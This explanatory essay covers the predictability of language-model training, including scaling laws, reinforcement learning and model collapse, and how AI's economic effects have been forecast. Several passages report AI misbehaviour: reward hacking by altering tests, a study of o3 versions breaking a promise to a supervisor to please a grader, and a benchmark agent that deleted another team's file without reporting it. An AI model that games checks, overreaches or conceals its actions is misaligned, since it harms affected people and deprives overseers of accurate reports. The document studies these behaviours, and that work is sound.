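A modern language model goes through both kinds of training. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader can be a simple program or another AI model. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem:

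advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of all attempts at that problem

Suppose a model tries a maths problem 16 times, gets it right four times, and scores 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so a right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

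Reinforcement learning used to take much less computing than pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used only 3.75% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how, by December 2026, reinforcement learning on balance used more computing than pre-training. Reflection AI pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks. If training by feedback is less predictable than training on recorded data, the problem now affects most of the computing used to train a model.

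### What scaling laws predict

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the error in pre-training falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022 and fitted this formula, a scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average error, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The error for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

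For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the error to 1.81. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

Such curves can work over a very long range. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's average error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing. But a developer can't tell from a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 whether the new model can draft a contract. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that some abilities remained hard to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on one test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 did very well.

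Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some sudden jumps in AI performance come from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a ten-digit answer might count only if every digit is right. If accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 90% and then to 98%, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 35% and then to 82%. Small gains in reliability can likewise make an AI system suddenly useful for long tasks, because one wrong step can ruin the result.

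### Why training by feedback is harder to predict

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so every adjustment to the model changes the data it learns from next. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a central cause of unstable training. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in ten attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and it will rarely have a success to learn from. Whether a skill develops therefore depends partly on what the model can already do and partly on luck.

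Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gives an extreme example. He trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order, and let it score its own answers from 0 to 9. Half of the runs used one wording of the scoring request and half used another, but the results differed widely even between runs with the same wording. Some of the models claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and one included full marks for itself in its answers. Zhong calls this a toy project, and developers of commercial models use much better graders. But the experiment shows how much the results of training can vary when nothing outside the model determines what counts as a good answer.

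Even a grader outside the model can reward the wrong thing. If the grader runs a program's tests, a model can pass by fixing the program or by altering the tests. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, a case of Goodhart's law.

A model may also learn a more general habit, reward-seeking, in which it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing the models' beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each. One copy was trained on invented documents in which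 the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
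| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while their choices between other authorities changed little. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product customers used. The result still makes test scores a weaker guide to behaviour at work, where there may be no grader or a different one.

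Developers would like to know in advance which habits training will encourage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. (An environment is a practice setting, for example a simulated office computer.)

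Suppose a model makes a million attempts, spread evenly over ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward at most 100,000 times. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 1,000. Working out what the grader checks could earn reward in all million attempts, however many environments there are. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach the same hypothesis, that variety favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks. The prediction matters because large training runs now use about a million environments, by Lambert's count. However, doing the task properly also earns reward in every environment, so variety should favour reward-seeking over honest work only where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit.

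### Reinforcement learning also follows curves

The scores themselves are more predictable than all this suggests. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) on reinforcement learning and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share at the start, and M is the ceiling it approaches. C is the computing used, C_mid is the computing needed for half the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They measured success on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training.

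But the choice of method greatly affected the results. Some variants became unstable beyond about 4,000 chip-hours, and some that performed better early on had lower ceilings. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer can therefore predict the results of a run that uses a stable method once it is under way, but has less basis for predicting what a new method will achieve.

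The predictions also extend less far than those for pre-training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of computing adds the same amount to the score. Both fit the existing results almost perfectly, although the first eventually levels off and the second rises forever. Predictions for maths were highly reliable up to twice the computing, while those for coding and planning varied more. By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average error across a 10,000-fold increase in computing.

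The changes that training makes inside a model can also be regular. Yuchen and colleagues studied 13 language models and ten training methods in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, and found that the most important part of the change followed a nearly straight line. By extrapolating from early in training, they made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

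Feedback does not make training chaotic when a reliable check determines the score, as in maths. But it is still hard to predict how the model gets its score, or how well it will do on tasks that people can't easily check.

### When AI learns from AI-generated data

Recorded text also increasingly includes AI output, which people publish and developers collect to train new models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each generation trains on the output of the one before, a process they called model collapse. The models' output first loses unusual material and eventually becomes repetitive or meaningless.

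They also analysed a simpler case, which *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises. Suppose a model estimates the average and variance (a measure of spread) of height from 100 people, then generates 100 imaginary heights for the next model to learn from. With 100 cases, the usual estimate of the variance is 1% too small on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 37% of the original, and in the long run the generated heights are all the same.

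But developers have no reason to throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that collapse no longer occurs if they keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. In a simple regression model, let e be the error after one generation. If each generation's output replaces the old data, the error after n generations is n × e. If the data accumulate, it is at most

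e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is therefore 10e with replacement but no more than 1.55e with accumulation.

AI-generated data can still be worse than real data even when a model trained on it avoids collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much of it can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse, though it reports that keeping enough real data can prevent this. Part of this disagreement is over the word "collapse", which some researchers use for errors that grow without limit and others for errors that stay higher than they would with real data.

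Checking AI output before training on it also changes the result. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and a program keeps the three that are correct, the next model learns from the program's checks as well as from the first model's output. Lambert describes developers generating and scoring new answers over many rounds, and models have improved rapidly under this approach. Unchecked AI text on the internet is more of a concern for model collapse than AI-generated solutions that have passed a good test.

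### Guessing and cheating in late 2026

Customers care less about how predictable training is than about what the finished model does when it doesn't know an answer or cannot do a task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the first of these with a set of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered)

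Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates in late 2026, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% of questions it did not get right implies a hallucination rate of about 57%.

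Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% of questions right and, with a hallucination rate of 4%, gets 1.6% wrong. Fable 5.2 gives 19 more right answers per hundred questions than this hypothetical model, but about ten more wrong ones. The cautious model is better if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

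Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing. If wrong answers cost a point, it loses an average of 0.6 points. Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed major tests without such a penalty for perpetuating guessing. When it introduced its own test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The best models have improved a lot since then.

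Published rates also depend on how they are measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then listed 2% later the same afternoon. OpenAI said it had corrected its figures to reflect the performance available to users.

Differences in cheating are even larger. The security company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat to complete them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

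| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figure for Neon comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) (OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors). Each is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a customer whose work resembles that scenario could see much more cheating than the average suggests. Developers with low rates also use reinforcement learning heavily, so reward hacking is not an unavoidable result of it.

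### The arithmetic of long tasks

Error rates that are tolerable in a ten-step job can ruin a longer one. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, then

chance that the whole job succeeds = pⁿ

where n is the number of steps. With 99% reliability per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
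| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A system that makes errors a tenth as often can complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. This helps explain why the length of tasks AI models can complete has grown so quickly. But if errors occur at a steady rate, a system that completes ten-hour tasks half the time succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes.

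Checking and retrying can change this greatly. Suppose a firm checks each of the 100 steps, and the system repeats any step that fails the check. The check catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work.

| What the firm checks | Accepted jobs that are correct | Work compared with a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 1.0 times |
| Each step, catching half of errors | 60% | about 1.0 times |
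| Each step, catching 90% of errors | 90% | about 1.0 times |
| Only the finished job, catching 90% of failures | 85% | 2.3 times |

The last column excludes the work of running the checks. The system does much less work when it checks each step than when it checks at the end, because it repeats one step instead of the whole job.

Retrying helps less when errors are not independent. If a system misunderstands 30% of its instructions in the same way every time, no number of attempts will raise its success rate above 70%. Retrying can even select for cheating. If an agent cannot do a task but fools the check in 5% of attempts, the firm has a 64% chance of accepting a fake result within 20 attempts. A firm that relies on automatic retries therefore needs a check that the agent cannot alter or fool.

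### Work that needs little supervision

When a person does the checking, the time saved on each task is roughly

a × T − c

where a is the share of results that are right, T is how long the person would take to do the task and c is how long the check takes. The formula assumes that the person catches every mistake and redoes those tasks from scratch. With an hour-long task and 80% accuracy, a five-minute check leaves a saving of 43 minutes, but a 45-minute check leaves only three.

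Developers can sell AI that works with little supervision mainly for tasks that a computer can check. Much programming qualifies, because tests can run automatically and a firm can undo a bad change. Programming is also among the main uses that Anthropic's customers pay for. A program can also verify a formal mathematical proof or compare account entries with bank records. The same checks give reinforcement learning a reliable score, so models tend to improve fastest at the work that is easiest to supervise. But tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for, so one coding benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs assesses whether a project's maintainer would accept the change.

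AI also suits work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, such as first drafts, product descriptions and summaries for internal use. Routine customer service can also qualify if the system passes unusual cases to staff and cannot promise large refunds. For these tasks, a model that indicates when it can't answer reliably is more useful than its accuracy alone would suggest.

Legal advice, medical decisions and payments need closer supervision because one plausible mistake can do more harm than many correct results do good. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis built with the legal software company Harvey, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. A lawyer who has to compare every statement with its source may save little time. Firms can reduce the supervision with better checks, such as software that matches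 each quotation to the original document. They can also require approval before an agent deletes a file or sends money. But a client has no quick way to check whether a legal strategy will win in court.

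## How well AI's economic effects have been forecast

Economists predict growth fairly well in ordinary years, because most years resemble the one before. They are much worse at predicting when growth will change, as it would in a boom from AI.

### Missed recessions and slow recognition

In 2018 Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani compared growth forecasts with results in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of the 153 recessions in those countries, the average private forecast had predicted only five by April of the year before. Forecasters usually underestimated how deep the recession would be until the year was almost over. Official forecasts did no better, and both also missed strong booms.

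Economists have also been slow to notice changes in productivity growth that had already happened. In 2007, Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams examined economists' predictions of long-run productivity growth made in the 1970s and 1990s. Growth sped up around 1995, but forecasters did not raise their long-run predictions substantially until the end of the decade. They had been similarly slow to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s. Their predictions closely matched a simple rule that repeatedly moves the estimated trend part of the way towards the latest data, much as exponential smoothing does. For example, if the estimate moves a tenth of the way each year and growth jumps from 1.5% to 2.5%, the estimate reaches only 1.9% after five years.

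Such caution is reasonable, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. The time it takes to distinguish a new trend from chance is roughly

years needed = (2σ / d)²

where σ is the typical yearly variation and d is the change in the trend. If σ is 1.2 percentage points, economists need about six years to confirm an extra point of growth and almost 600 to confirm an extra tenth. Even if AI began adding a full point a year in 2026, the national figures alone would not establish it until about the end of 2031.

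The slowdown after 2004 took even longer to recognise, partly because the financial crisis hid it. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, argued in a 2014 paper that productivity had slowed before the recession began. That year the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected potential output for 2017 about 7% lower than it had projected in 2007. Much of the cut came from trends that had weakened before the crisis.

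### Why forecasts of AI's effect differ so much

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth, including a 2023 estimate of 2.8 percentage points by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. People who work in AI often predict much faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30% or more is possible.

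| Forecast | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | Extra TFP growth over ten years |
| CBO | 0.1 points | Extra productivity growth, 2026–36 |
| OECD economists, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points | Extra TFP growth over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | Extra labour productivity growth over ten years |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% | Total growth that AI could bring |
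| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | Total growth that could occur within a decade |

Part of the difference is a matter of definition. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms buy more equipment and labour productivity rises further. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the growth-accounting identity gives

extra labour productivity growth = extra TFP growth / labour's share of costs

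With a labour share of 0.6, an extra 0.6 points of TFP growth becomes one point of labour productivity growth. This conversion makes a forecast about two-thirds larger, so it can explain only a small part of the spread in the table, where the highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest.

Estimates also depend on which years they cover. Arnon's estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model is 0.2 points in the peak year, about 0.15 points averaged over the decade to 2035, and less than 0.04 points in the long run. Goldman's ten-year forecast period begins only once firms have widely adopted AI, so its forecast could be right even if little happened before 2030. Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe what AI could do, whereas the CBO tries to estimate the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

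Most of the remaining gap comes from assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how much that will change the economy. Cunningham thinks the main disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, but a survey published in March 2026 suggests otherwise.

### Economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They predicted economic growth both overall and under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply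 and reliably as people do them now.

| Economists' median forecasts for 2025–29 | Average probability | GDP growth per year | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | 47% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Rapid progress | 14% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Overall forecast | – | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The AI specialists also predicted GDP growth of 2.5% overall, and 3.7% with rapid progress. Both are higher than most official and private forecasts, which cluster around 2%, but far below Amodei's. Economists' main reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, but they also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips.

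Averaging the productivity forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, gives 2.4%, but the overall forecast is 2.0%, the same as the forecast for slow progress. Medians need not average out exactly, but the economists may have given AI less weight when they were not thinking about a particular scenario. Karger and colleagues think the survey's prominent display of historical data could have pulled the answers towards past growth rates. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey.

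Karger and colleagues then broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030. Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 79%. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how good AI will become for only 0.3%. The rest came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would occur.

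A rough calculation shows why the scenarios mattered so little. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds one percentage point to growth, the variance it creates is

0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12

The total variance was about 2.2, so the choice of scenario accounts for only about 5% of it.

This is good evidence that economists disagree more about economics than about AI, but it does not refute Cunningham. He compared published forecasts, including some by people who expect AI to improve far beyond the rapid scenario, and hardly anyone in the survey seems to have expected that much progress. Two economists who both considered rapid progress may also have imagined different systems. Still, different views of AI's capabilities cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the economists expected growth of only 3.3% from AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and Amodei would presumably expect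 much more.

### Forecasts of capability and revenue were too low

Benjamin Todd, a writer who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

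| What they predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
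| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The July revenue figure may be too high, because earlier reports overstated OpenAI's revenue. The superforecasters' forecast was too low either way, since the two companies' revenue had reached about $130 billion by the end of October. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI developers by the end of 2026 is probably too high.

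These misses are related, so they are not separate pieces of evidence that forecasters are always too cautious about AI. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because the faster trend continued, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all likely to be too low. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for this at the end of 2025.

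Some people did expect AI to progress faster than it has. Todd estimates that developments AI company leaders predicted in six months took between six and 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

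Pessimistic forecasts have also done badly. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a commentator, called Meta a dying company. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. But most of that revenue comes from advertising, so its growth is weak evidence of whether businesses gain from buying AI.

### Productivity forecasts may not be too low

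Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology, but they correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Unexpected advances in AI therefore do not quickly produce unexpected economic effects, and forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are not necessarily too low just because forecasts of the technology were.

A large error in forecasting AI's progress can also be small relative to the economy. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was about $40 billion too low by October, which is a huge error for anyone valuing the two companies but only about 0.1% of American GDP. Solving a famous mathematics problem adds even less to output in the short run, since few firms needed the answer.

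Faster adoption is a better reason to raise the productivity forecasts. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected generative AI to assist with about 10% of working hours in 2030, up from a little over 3% in 2024. If Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 measures roughly the same thing, and the share keeps rising by the same amount each year, it will reach 10% around the end of 2027. Productivity would then rise sooner than the economists expected, if the extra hours of AI use are as valuable as they assumed.

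News about AI seems to have changed economists' growth forecasts very little. People who answered a similar survey in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than those in the main survey, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. Either economists are right that adoption limits growth more than capability does, or they are adjusting as slowly as forecasters did in the 1990s. Results up to 2026 fit both explanations.

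### The Congressional Budget Office adds AI to its forecast

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) forecasts determine how much money Congress expects to have. In January 2026, the CBO (2026) listed generative AI among the things that would support growth in 2027 and 2028. Its ten-year projections in February included a productivity adjustment for AI for the first time, as CSIS notes. The think tank AEI puts the adjustment at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036.

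According to CSIS, a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves the total deficit over ten years by about $300 billion. Faster growth shrinks the deficit by bringing in more tax. The Congressional Budget Office expects deficits totaling $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036, so $300 billion is a little over 1% of the total. With faster growth, about three-quarters of the extra output comes in the second half of the decade, because the gain compounds.

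Philip Luck of CSIS warns that mistaking a temporary rise in productivity for a lasting one could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing. If each tenth of a point of annual productivity growth changes borrowing by $300 billion, growth would have to fall short of the forecast by about 0.7 points a year to add that much. AI alone could not cause a shortfall that large, because the CBO's forecast includes only 0.1 points from it. The CBO also does not seem to have assumed that the recent boom will last. Karger and colleagues put its forecast of TFP growth at about 0.8% a year for 2025–29, slightly below the 1.0% that BLS recorded for 2019–25, although the two measures may differ a little. An error of $2.2 trillion is possible if productivity does very badly, but it is a poor estimate of the risk from the AI assumption.

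The assumption could also be too low. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI, though he added, "I don't think anybody can know". A lasting boost would hold down public debt. In an earlier CBO scenario reported in The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year left federal debt at 113% of GDP in 2055 instead of 156%. But Elmendorf points out that governments would probably spend some of the gain helping people whose work AI disrupts.

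Other influences on GDP may be much larger than the CBO's adjustment for AI. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates that lower immigration will reduce annual economic growth by almost a third (cited in Fortune, 2026). If growth would otherwise be about 2% a year, that is more than half a percentage point.

### How forecasts change investment and policy

Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom in data centre construction to both current and expected demand for AI, so forecasts affect GDP well before anyone can check them. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate of GDP. Much of that equipment was imported, which limited its effect on GDP.

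The feedback is probably too weak for an optimistic forecast to make itself true. In Furman's simulation, the extra data-centre investment and the rise in share prices together raised GDP by 0.6% over a little more than two years, or about a quarter of a point a year. Suppose that growth would be 1.8% without any excitement about AI, and that each extra point of forecast growth brings a quarter of a point of actual growth:

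actual growth = 1.8 + 0.25 × (forecast − 1.8)

If everyone believes a forecast of 2.8%, growth is 2.05%. The forecast raises growth by a quarter of a point but is still 0.75 points too high. Only a forecast of 1.8% would be exactly right. But investors may take the extra growth as the first sign that AI is working and spend even more.

Capital Economics, a consultancy, thinks a retreat from AI investment would slow American growth but probably not cause a recession, as long as demand for AI services holds up. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), two of the consultancy's reasons are that data-centre projects take a long time and that technology companies have hired few people. Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, would be more likely to suffer.

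Forecasts can affect interest rates too. The Trump administration has used the expected productivity boost from AI to argue for lower rates. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, adopted the same argument, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). If AI lets firms produce more at lower cost, the central bank can allow faster growth without higher inflation. Alan Greenspan similarly resisted raising rates as chairman in 1996 because he suspected that the official figures understated productivity, and he was right. But lower rates encourage spending at once, while the productivity gains may come years later or not at all. If they don't come, inflation rises and the central bank has to raise rates again.

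Good news about future productivity might reduce growth at first. In a model by Edge, Laubach and Williams, people who immediately recognise a lasting rise in productivity growth expect to be richer later, so they want to spend more and work less now. Interest rates rise, and investment and employment fall. If people learn about the change slowly, as they did in the 1990s, investment and employment boom instead. The AI boom does not fit the first case well, because companies are investing heavily in an expected productivity gain that is barely visible in the statistics.

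Governments can also weaken growth by counting on AI too early. CSIS warns that politicians may rely on AI to make up for the growth lost to trade barriers and immigration restrictions. An optimistic forecast would then be less likely to come true because it encouraged policies that slow the economy.

### What can be predicted one or two years ahead

Next year's spending on data centres is the easiest of AI's economic effects to predict, because large technology companies announce their budgets, sign contracts in advance and take a long time to finish projects. Forecasts two years ahead are less reliable, since companies have time to cancel projects if share prices or demand fall.

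| Quantity | One or two years ahead | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending | Good for next year, weaker after that | Companies cancel or expand projects |
| Scores on AI tests | Fair, if the recent trend continues | Progress speeds up or slows down |
| AI companies' revenue | Direction likely, size very uncertain | Demand, prices and competition |
| GDP growth | Fair in ordinary years | Recessions and booms |
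| Productivity growth | Poor | Large yearly swings and revisions |
| AI's contribution to productivity | Very poor | Nobody can observe it directly |

Forecasters can extrapolate test scores and revenue because new results arrive every few weeks or months. They should still give wide ranges, because a forecast that revenue will double in a year gets the direction right but is badly wrong if revenue triples.

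GDP growth is harder to predict than its usual steadiness suggests. The first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, higher than economists had expected even after the quarter had ended. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth would average between 1% and 4% a year over 2025–29. That range includes both a disappointing AI boom and a very successful one.

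AI's contribution to productivity is its least predictable economic effect because economists cannot measure it directly, even afterwards. They have to compare actual productivity with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If one forecaster predicted that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and another predicted 0.5, both could therefore claim in 2030 to have been right. They could test their reasoning sooner by also predicting things that can be measured from surveys and company records, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, how much time it saves them and how much of the saved time they spend producing more.
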